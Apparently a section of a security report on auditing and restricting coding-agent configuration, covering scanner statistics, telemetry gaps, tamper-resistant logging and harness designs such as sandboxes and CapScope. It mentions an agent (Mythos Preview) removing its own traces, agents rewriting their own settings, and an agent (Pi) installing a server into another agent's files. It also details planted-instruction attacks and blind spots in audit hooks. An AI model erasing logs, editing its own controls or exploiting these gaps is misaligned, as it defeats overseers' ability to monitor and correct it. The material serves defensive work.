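| Broad permission to run commands, in settings | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% |
| Broad permission to use tools, in a skill | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| Any of these | 409 | 15.4% | |

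A broad permission might let the agent run any Python program without asking. The permission is more limited when a skill grants it, because Claude Code applies it only until the user's next message and still enforces rules that forbid an action or require a prompt. At most 19 setups had more than one of the three problems, so an auditor who checks only for unpinned packages would miss most of the broad permissions.

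The 24.5% figure is more useful than the 9.8% to a team that uses MCP, because the lower figure includes many setups that have no servers and so could not have had the problem. The skill collections' score of zero for unpinned servers is also uninformative, because the researchers defined a collection as having no MCP configuration.

### From 678 flagged setups to 475

The scanner first flagged 678 setups. The study's final count is 475, which includes some missing descriptions and formatting faults as well as the security findings.

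| Stage | Setups flagged | Removed at this stage |
| :- | :- | :- |
| All 31 checks | 678 (25.5%) | |
| Six selected checks | 503 (18.9%) | 175 |
| After correcting a mistaken rule | 488 (18.3%) | 15 |
| After reviewing the context | 475 (17.9%) | 13 |

Most of the fall came from counting fewer kinds of problem. The researchers kept a check only if a second program could confirm or reject at least 50 of its findings, and confirmed at least 97% of those. The review also had to uphold at least 80% of the cases where the check flagged a repository. Twenty-five checks failed these requirements or had nothing to report. Nobody had established that the 175 setups dropped at this stage were safe. The researchers also chose the six checks using the same repositories they then reported on, so the checks might do less well on new ones.

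The last stage dealt with findings whose meaning depended on context, such as an unpinned package in a test file or a template. A language model, Claude Fable 5.1, judged the disputed cases. One researcher then reviewed the results by hand and agreed with 93.3% of 743 labels, but with only 70.7% of the 157 that the model had decided. For those 157, the study's measure of agreement beyond chance was 0.23, where 1 is perfect, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 62% agreement.

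The model's verdicts are therefore weak evidence about any particular repository. They hardly affect the total, though, which would have ranged from 474 setups if every disputed case had been rejected to 488 if all had been accepted.

### An error that both programs shared

The mistaken rule concerned `find`, a command that searches for files and can also delete them or run another program on each one. The scanner therefore treated a standing permission for any `find` command as permission to run anything. According to Claude Code's documentation, however, Claude Code still requires approval when a `find` command would run a program or delete files, even with that permission.

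The second program had confirmed these findings. It downloaded the flagged repositories again and applied the same written rules independently, and across the whole study its results differed from the scanner's in only 112 of 8,547 cases (1.3%). But the same team wrote both programs and built the same false assumption about how Claude Code behaves into both. The researchers discovered the error by reading the documentation and removed 62 findings.

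Comparing two programs can expose a coding error in one of them, but if they agree, that shows only that they apply a rule in the same way, not that the rule is correct. A better test would be to give Claude Code the permission and see whether it asks before running the risky form. Kapner and colleagues recommend building a set of such tests for each version of each agent. They had not tested the other permissions they counted in this way, so more errors of the same kind could remain.

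No one checked the setups that the scanner passed, so the study doesn't show how many problems the scanner missed. Its rules omit some build tools that run code and some Git permissions. The scanners in the HookPry tests missed nearly half of the malicious samples, which suggests that this one could have missed many problems too.

The study also measured only what the configurations declare, and harm depends on further events, such as an attacker taking over the server package. A team may have deliberately granted a broad permission inside a sandbox with no credentials. The 15.4% is best read as the share of these setups with a decision worth reviewing. The study did not estimate how many were exploitable or test whether its recommended fixes reduce attacks.

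### Watching what actually starts

Runtime records can reveal what a search of the files misses. In Datadog's experiment with Claude Code, a record of processes would have shown the agent starting a program called Git from inside the project folder. Datadog Security Labs recommends combining several facts about each process:

- The parent process shows whether the agent started the program or the developer did so from a terminal.
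- The resolved program path is the full location of the file that ran. It distinguishes the real Git from another program with the same name.
- The working directory and environment variables show which project the program was serving and what might have influenced it.
- The start time shows whether the program ran before the first prompt. If it did, the model had not yet had a chance to ask for it, so the harness or a configuration file is the likely cause.

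Any one of these signals alone would raise constant alarms. Claude Code normally runs Git at startup, and local MCP servers normally start before the first prompt. JavaScript projects usually keep their installed tools inside the project folder, so a program path there is often harmless. A copy of Git inside the project that starts before the first prompt is much harder to explain. Datadog gives no figures for how many false alarms remain when a team combines the signals. A team would also have to record ordinary sessions first to learn what is normal for its projects.

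A team can find the time of the first prompt in Claude Code's telemetry, the activity records it can send to a monitoring system. These records include an event for each prompt the user submits. Anthropic's *Monitoring* advises sorting events by timestamp because the sequence numbers reset whenever Claude Code restarts.

Process records also miss some code. A Python startup file runs inside the Python process that the developer meant to start, so the list of processes looks normal. Claude Code plugins can also register hooks as JavaScript functions, which run inside Claude Code (Anthropic). Finding these requires reading the files, so an audit needs to check both the files and the process records.

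### What harnesses record about changes

Comparing files with a baseline shows that something changed between two audits. A harness can sometimes record when the change happened. Claude Code can do this through telemetry events and through hooks that respond to changes.

| Claude Code record | What it covers | What it leaves out |
| :- | :- | :- |
| `ConfigChange` hook event | Changes during a session to settings files, skill files and managed settings files | Apparently the MCP file and the scripts that hooks call |
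| `FileChanged` hook event | Any change to a file the team has named, whatever made it | Files that nobody named |
| `InstructionsLoaded` hook event | CLAUDE.md and rule files that enter the model's context | Other text the model reads |
| Telemetry: hook registered | Each hook at session start, with its event, type and source | The command it runs |
| Telemetry: plugin loaded | Each enabled plugin, and whether it has hooks or MCP servers | The names of most third-party plugins, by default |
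| Telemetry: MCP connection | Each connection, failure and disconnection | The server's name, by default |

A `ConfigChange` hook can also block a change, except to managed settings. When it does, Claude Code doesn't apply the new settings to the running session and only writes a line to its debug log, without notifying the user or the model. The edited file presumably stays on disk, in which case the next session would load the change unless somebody had restored the old version. Changes made while no session is running don't trigger the hook, so it can't replace the comparison with a baseline.

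Anthropic's descriptions of this event differ slightly. The hooks guide mentions changes by "an external process or editor", while the reference page mentions any change during a session. A team that wants to catch an agent editing its own settings should test that case before relying on the hook.

Some teams run a hook after each use of Claude's file-editing tools. Anthropic warns that this misses files the agent changes through shell commands, and suggests also getting a list of modified files from Git. By default, that list omits files covered by the project's ignore rules, which normally include the local settings file where Claude Code saves a user's standing approvals. It also omits Git's own configuration and the user's home folder. A `FileChanged` hook can cover some of these files if the team names them.

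The telemetry has no event for edits to settings files, but a reviewer can still notice a new hook by comparing the hooks registered in successive sessions. An attacker who replaced the command in an existing hook wouldn't change that record, because the registration event doesn't include the command. Claude Code records full hook definitions in a separate event when a hook runs, but only if the team has turned on two further options. When a user chooses at a permission prompt not to be asked again, the telemetry records that lasting change directly.

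Claude Code exports none of this to a team's monitoring system by default. Anthropic leaves baseline comparison and alerting to the system that receives the events. Cline, another coding agent, emits events when it finds and runs hooks, but only if someone has enabled telemetry.

### Keeping the records out of the agent's reach

An agent that can change its settings can often change a log stored beside them, much as Mythos Preview once removed its own traces. Malware running under the developer's account could also change the log.

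Anthropic's own examples of auditing are useful demonstrations, but anyone who can edit the files they rely on can switch off the audit. One example puts the audit hook in the user's settings file, and the other calls a script inside the project folder. Sandboxing the agent's shell commands doesn't fully solve the problem, because Claude Code runs hook commands outside the sandbox.

An audit hook is safer if an administrator defines it in managed settings, keeps its script in a folder that ordinary users can't write to, and sends the records to another machine. Claude Code exports events every five seconds by default, so an intruder who stops the export can't retract events already sent. If a developer is clearly working but no records arrive, someone should find out why.

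Even when managed settings specify where Claude Code sends its records, a user's setting can turn off a whole category of them unless the administrator has also locked the setting that selects that category. Before version 2.1.217, a user's settings could also redirect some of the records (Anthropic).

Even intact records don't always show whether the developer or Claude Code made a change, because Claude Code acts under the developer's identity. An investigator has to compare the change with the agent's recorded commands and file edits. Those records include the actual commands and file names only if the team turned on detailed logging beforehand.

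Operating system records are a useful second source because they don't depend on the harness reporting correctly. Gore (2026) chose an operating-system sandbox in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* partly because it is outside the agent's reach, and the same reasoning applies to logs.

### The MITRE ATLAS entry

When an audit finds a malicious change to an agent's configuration, investigators can classify it under a standard identifier, AML.T0081, from MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The security company Zenity lists this entry among 14 techniques and subtechniques that it and MITRE added to the catalogue.

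According to MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, attackers change an agent's configuration because the change outlasts any single agent and affects every agent that shares the configuration. Examples include altering the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), changing the settings of connected tools, and turning off a control that requires human approval. The 2025 Copilot flaw closely fits the last example. A related entry, *AI Agent*, describes attackers using a changed configuration to keep control of an agent, and mentions agents that an attacker has told not to report their actions.

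The ATLAS entry is more useful for labelling an incident than for preventing one. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, has nothing mapped to it yet. PromptRiskDB's *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS data from May 2026, also shows no linked defences. It lists three case studies, all demonstrations by researchers, and rates the technique "demonstrated" rather than "realized", the ATLAS rating for techniques seen in real attacks. The worms that planted agent hooks in 2026 seem to justify the higher rating, and MITRE may have updated the entry since that copy was made.

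MITRE's definition also covers only what adversaries do. But an agent may change the same kind of file to open itself to the network because its owner asked to connect from a laptop. An audit that looks only for signs of an attack could miss that change, even though it leaves the machine just as exposed.

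## How can an agent harness limit what configuration may do?

A harness can limit in advance what a configuration entry can do. This complements auditing, which finds a dangerous entry only after somebody has added it, and often after it has run. The available designs cover different gaps, and each makes the developer's work somewhat slower or less convenient.

A fictional project helps to compare the ways a harness can limit configuration. `ferry-times` is a small website with a hook that runs a formatter after each edit, a local MCP server that queries a test database, and an AGENTS.md file with an instruction for agents to run the tests before they finish.

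### Waiting for the developer's answer

The most basic rule is that a harness ignores project-controlled settings until the developer trusts the project. Codex loads a project's configuration files only once the project is trusted, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. VS Code's Restricted Mode also disables agents, so the developer has to read an unfamiliar project without one.

Settings that only remove permissions can apply immediately. Kilo, another coding agent, lets a project turn the sandbox on or cut off its network access. The project can't disable a sandbox that the user has turned on for all projects, or add folders that programs may write to. A bad setting of this kind might stop the agent from working, but it can't give the project more access.

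This rule gives no protection once the developer trusts a project. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* explains that in VS Code, a project's MCP servers inherit the folder's trust. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* therefore advises developers to read the tasks, hooks and server commands before they trust a project.

### Running Git without the repository's commands

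When a harness calls Git in the background, it can override the settings that start programs, as Claude Code now does with the file-monitor setting. It has to do this on every call, because both `git status` and `git diff` can start the file-monitor program (The Hacker News).

The override can cause problems in some projects. Git may be slow in a very large repository without the helper, and it may report unchanged large files as modified without the filters that Git LFS uses.

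Some settings can mislead a harness without running any code. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` and shows the result to the classifier that reviews the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the result includes untracked files even if the repository's configuration hides them. Otherwise the classifier might approve deleting files that it was never shown.

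These overrides apply only to the harness's own calls. When the model runs Git in a shell, Git normally uses the repository's settings, so the command needs to run in a sandbox.

### Taking dangerous settings from outside the project

A harness can refuse certain settings from a project even after the developer trusts that project. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists nine that Codex ignores in project files, including the address for model requests, the notification setting and the telemetry settings. Codex prints a warning at startup when it finds one, so the developer also learns that something in the project may be wrong.

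Claude Code doesn't let either settings file in the project folder select auto mode or the mode without permission prompts (Anthropic). Covering both files matters because, as Utevsky points out, a hostile project could include the supposedly personal file as well as the shared one.

When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends broad standing approvals, such as rules that allow any shell command or any Python program, and restores them when the user leaves the mode. Narrow rules, such as Anthropic's example of `npm test`, stay in force, even though the project's files still determine what that command runs.

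Administrators can also make the harness accept some settings only from the managed level. PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, a security vendor's summary, lists separate Claude Code options for hooks, MCP servers and permission rules. Under the server option, users can still add a server, but it runs only if the administrator's list allows it. This prevents a project from adding names to that list.

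Codex has a comparable list of approved servers. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, a server must match both an approved name and an approved command or web address, and an empty list disables all servers. An administrator can also block every hook that isn't managed.

If Codex has no valid saved copy of an organization's cloud-delivered rules and can't download them, it runs without them. Codex also reads a rules file installed on the machine, so an organization that can't accept that risk should put its essential limits in that file.

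### Keeping the agent out of its own configuration

If the agent can't write to configuration files, planted text can't cause it to add a hook or remove an approval step. Harnesses mostly use a weaker protection and require extra approval for such writes.

Claude Code keeps a list of protected paths. In auto mode, the classifier reviews any write to these paths, even one that a rule would otherwise allow. The classifier also blocks Claude from sending keystrokes to Claude Code's own terminal window, which would be another way to change its permissions. But the mode without permission prompts allows writes to protected paths, as do some planning sessions in which that mode is available (Anthropic).

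*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports that all three agents it examined could rewrite their own settings when permission prompts were off. VS Code can ask the user before an agent edits a sensitive file, but Microsoft warns that the prompt doesn't reliably cover changes made by shell commands and that automatic approval can skip it.

An agent can also change another agent's configuration. In a test, Gore asked Pi, a minimal open-source coding agent, to install a malicious MCP server. Pi has no built-in support for MCP. Instead of reporting this, it searched the disk, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there, which Gore had not expected. A harness that protects only its own files would not have prevented this, but an operating-system sandbox can keep the agent out of other programs' folders.

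Such limits make the agent less useful to developers who want help with setup. In `ferry-times`, the agent could no longer add a second MCP server by itself. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to propose the change and the developer to apply it from outside the session.

### Starting hooks and servers inside the sandbox

Many sandboxes cover only the commands that the model runs. Claude Code runs hook commands outside its sandbox. Zed protects Git's own files from commands that its agent runs, but its sandbox does not cover language servers, extensions or editor tasks.

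When GitHub (2026) introduced Copilot's local sandbox in June, the sandbox isolated only shell commands. It can now also cover MCP servers and language servers if someone configures it to (Microsoft). The sandbox allows outbound internet access by default, so a hostile server could still send out any data it can read.

In `ferry-times`, the formatter needs to change project files but doesn't need the network, while the database server needs one network connection and perhaps no project files. A single sandbox for both has to allow everything either one needs. Separate limits are safer, but somebody has to write them and update them when the tools change.

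A harness can also run itself inside the sandbox. Gore built a version of Pi called SHarD that does this. When a session starts, SHarD restarts itself in a sandbox unless it is already in one. Every program it then starts has the same restrictions and cannot lift them during the session.

Adding the same sandbox to existing products was harder. Claude Code could not connect to the model until Gore allowed traffic to an outside monitoring company. The sandbox's network filter conflicted with Codex's own network proxy, so Gore had to leave the filter off.

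### The July 2026 tests

Gore tested whether a security team could package such controls and give them to every developer. Besides the sandbox, the controls were a scanner for new skills, a ban on certain shell commands, and a filter for malicious content. Gore scored each configuration on 23 simple tests, giving one point for a pass and half a point for a mixed result.

| Control | Claude Code | Codex | Pi, then SHarD |
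| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Sandbox | 58.3% to 100% | 50.0% to 83.3% | 66.7% to 100% |
| Skill scanner | 58.3% to 100% | 16.7% to 75.0% | 58.3% to 100% |
| Command ban | 50.0% to 100% | 50.0% to 50.0% | 50.0% to 100% |
| Content filter | 66.7% to 66.7% | 61.1% to 61.1% | 37.5% to 44.4%, without the filter |
| All tests | 60.9% to 87.0% | 45.7% to 69.6% | 52.3% to 78.3% |

The filter responded in only one of its nine tests, and it misclassified the skill scanner as an attack, so Gore left it out of SHarD. SHarD's small gain in that row was partly luck, because in one test the agent noticed the skill scanner and became more cautious, but it didn't do so again in similar tests.

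The 100% scores come from 14 tests across three categories, which checked whether each control worked at all. They don't show how well the controls would withstand a determined attacker. The tests also covered material an agent meets while working, not project settings that take effect at startup. They do show that a team can distribute these controls with one install command without making them less effective in basic tests. Scanning a skill took about two to eight minutes, while the same tests took 18 to 30 seconds without the scanner.

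### Opening unfamiliar projects where there is little to steal

A disposable virtual machine limits the damage when every other control fails. The developer opens and works on the project inside the machine, then deletes the machine along with any hook or startup file the project installed there.

This works only if the machine has no valuable credentials. *Ring-0 by Default* notes that agents keep credentials in environment variables and configuration files, and that every tool, helper agent and MCP server they start inherits them. Microsoft cautions that a dev container's access to the host and network depends on its configuration.

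The drawback is that a developer without credentials can't push the finished work. GitHub's *using local sandboxing* describes a partial solution in Copilot's sandbox. Programs inside it receive placeholder credentials, and a local proxy replaces them with the real ones only for approved addresses. A malicious program can't copy the real credential, but it may be able to use it during the session. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* explains how to turn this access off, after which pushing a branch or opening a pull request from the sandbox may fail.

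The developer also has to review the resulting code before using it elsewhere, since deleting the machine doesn't remove anything harmful from the files copied from it.

### What the products do

The table separates protections that are on by default from those that someone has to configure. The entries for Cursor CLI and Gemini CLI cover only the behaviour Utevsky observed, so a dash there doesn't mean the product lacks a control.

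| Product and date | On by default | The user can turn on | An administrator must set |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code, October and November 2026 | Project rules that allow actions, and most environment settings, wait for trust. Projects can't select auto mode or the mode without prompts. Writes to protected paths get extra review. | Sandbox for shell commands | Managed-only hooks, MCP servers and permission rules; a ban on auto mode |
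| Codex, June 2026 | Project settings and hooks wait for trust. Codex ignores nine project settings. | Stricter sandbox and approval modes | Limits on those modes; managed-only hooks; a list of approved MCP servers |
| VS Code with Copilot, November and December 2026 | Agents don't run in Restricted Mode. Actions without prior approval need confirmation. | Sandbox, in preview on macOS and Linux and experimental on Windows; network limits | A compulsory sandbox; limits on permission levels |
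| Cursor CLI, May 2026 | A trust prompt mentions MCP servers without listing them. | – | – |
| Gemini CLI, May 2026 | A trust prompt names each MCP server. | – | – |

The strongest protections are mostly in the last two columns, so a developer who keeps the default settings relies heavily on the trust prompt. Utevsky notes that individual developers can use managed settings for Claude Code without an IT department by putting the settings file on their own machines.

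Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that the Claude and Codex harnesses in VS Code are disabled when an organization's managed Copilot settings apply, because they can't enforce those settings. An administrator can make an exception for these harnesses, but they still can't enforce the settings (Microsoft).

### Tying permission to the agent's session

The designs above control configuration files and the programs they start. An instruction file is harder to control because the model may follow its instructions. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, which decides what each agent may do before any agent reads the project's text.

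CapScope works like this:

1. A language model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
2. Ordinary code checks this prediction and fixes it as the upper limit for the whole task.
3. The main agent divides the work among helper agents. Each helper receives only permissions that fall within the limit and that its part of the task requires.
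4. The harness checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it, which it stores outside the conversation.

Each permission, or capability, is a pair (*e*, φ), where *e* is a type of effect (read, write or run) and φ is a test on the details of a call, such as a file path. A call goes ahead only if the agent holds a capability whose *e* matches the call's effect and whose φ accepts the call's details. A helper can receive (*e*, φ′) only if φ also accepts everything φ′ accepts.

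Suppose an agent is fixing a bug, and the test results contain a planted instruction to change a source file. The helper that runs the tests sees the instruction but has no permission to edit source files, and the helper with that permission doesn't run the tests. A single policy for the whole task would have to allow both actions, because fixing the bug requires both.

Bouras and colleagues compared four arrangements on five small Python repairs. They planted the same request in five places, including a README, AGENTS.md and the test output, and ran each combination three times.

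| Permissions | Planted action carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| No added limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list hardly helped, because the planted actions looked like ordinary project work. Under CapScope, the model still tried to carry out the planted action in 34 runs, so the improvement came mostly from the harness's checks, not from a more cautious model.

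All three successful attacks used AGENTS.md. The main agent normally reads this file while deciding how to divide the work, and text planted there can influence which permissions the agent requests for a helper. The upper limit on those permissions still applies, but it may allow what the attacker wants.

CapScope completed four fewer repairs than the setup with no added limits. In two of its seven failures, the initial prediction left out permission to edit the buggy file. In three others, the agent finished the repair but the run reached its time limit. The mean time was long partly because agents repeated refused requests; the median was 208 seconds. A person watching the session could have stopped the repeated requests or approved a missing permission, but the experiment didn't allow either.

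The experiment used one model, qwen3.5-flash, on tasks much smaller than most professional work. A large change to a project would be harder to predict from file names, so CapScope might block more legitimate steps.

CapScope also checks only the agent's tool calls, so it would not stop a hook. It does not cover harmful code inside tests that the agent may run either, which is why Bouras and colleagues say a sandbox is still necessary.

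### Credentials that stop working when the configuration changes

Another group of proposals would let outside services refuse an agent whose configuration has changed. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a certificate that contains a hash of the agent's approved skills and tools. The agent gets access only while the hash of its current skills and tools matches the one in the certificate. Adding or updating a tool changes the hash, but changing the agent's memories or preferences doesn't.

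*Anumati* (2026) puts more into the hash, including the model, the system prompt and the settings that affect how the agent reasons. When the hash changes, the service reviews what the agent has agreed to. A bank might do this after any change, while a less sensitive service might wait for a new version.

For `ferry-times`, this could mean that an agent with an unexpected new MCP server loses access to the company's deployment service. The new server could still read files on the developer's machine, and any ordinary token it found there would still work.

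Like hash-based hook approval, the proposals can detect changes only in what they hash. For closed-source tools, *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* hashes the public description, so a tool's behavior could change without changing the hash. Both proposals define their hashes over tools, skills or model settings, so a harness would have to add hooks and similar entries itself. The program that calculates the hash must also be outside the agent's control, or a compromised agent could report the old value.

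*Agent Authenticator* (2026) addresses part of this problem by keeping the agent's keys in hardware, so the agent can't copy them elsewhere, and by checking the environment in which the agent runs. A person signs a grant that gives the agent limited authority.

Frequent updates are the main practical obstacle, because each new version of a formatter could cut off the agent's access and add to prompt fatigue. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and listed enforcement while an agent is running among the main unsolved problems.

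### One project, layer by layer

This table applies a strict version of each design to `ferry-times`.

| Layer | Formatter hook | Database server | AGENTS.md |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Wait for trust | Refused until the developer trusts the project | Refused until then | Kept from the model until then |
| Safe Git calls | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Dangerous settings only from user or administrator | Refused unless one of them has approved it | Refused unless one of them has approved it | Allowed, but it can't grant permissions |
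| Protected configuration | Runs, but the harness asks before the agent changes it | Runs, but the harness asks before the agent changes it | The harness asks before the agent changes it |
| Sandbox | May change project files, but not use the network | May reach the test database and nothing else | The tests run within the same limits |
| Disposable machine | Allowed | Allowed, with a copy of the test database | Allowed |
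| CapScope | Not checked | Needs a new kind of permission | Tests allowed if the task's limit includes them |
| Credentials tied to configuration | Services ask again if it changes and the hash covers it | Services ask again if it changes | Services ask again if it changes and the hash covers it |

Suppose an attacker steals a colleague's account and changes the hook to start a different program. Everyone on the team has already trusted the project, so the first layer has no effect. A harness that accepts hooks only from the user or administrator would ignore the change. If the team allows project hooks, the main protection is the sandbox, which may still let the program damage the project's files, and CapScope wouldn't detect the attack.

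### Teams still need shared automation

A team could reasonably object that the third layer defeats the purpose of a shared hook. Anthropic recommends committing a settings file so that everyone who clones the project gets the same hooks, permissions and plugins. If each person has to approve these separately, some will forget and submit code in the wrong format.

The team can keep the automation but change where it is approved. Utevsky suggests that developers opt in once in their own user settings. A company can instead put the hook in managed settings, if it also looks after the script that the hook runs. It could also distribute a prepared harness, as Gore did by adding seven files and changing one. Every developer then runs the installer, so the team has to protect it at least as carefully as the project.

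Rules that only restrict the agent can stay in the project, because a stranger who changes them gains little. The same goes for a plain description of which formatter to use, as long as each developer's own settings decide whether it runs automatically.

Open-source projects face the hardest case because they can't manage their contributors' machines. They can check formatting on a server, in a job without access to secrets, whenever someone opens a pull request. A contributor who declines the hook may have to run the formatter by hand, but the project still gets correctly formatted code.
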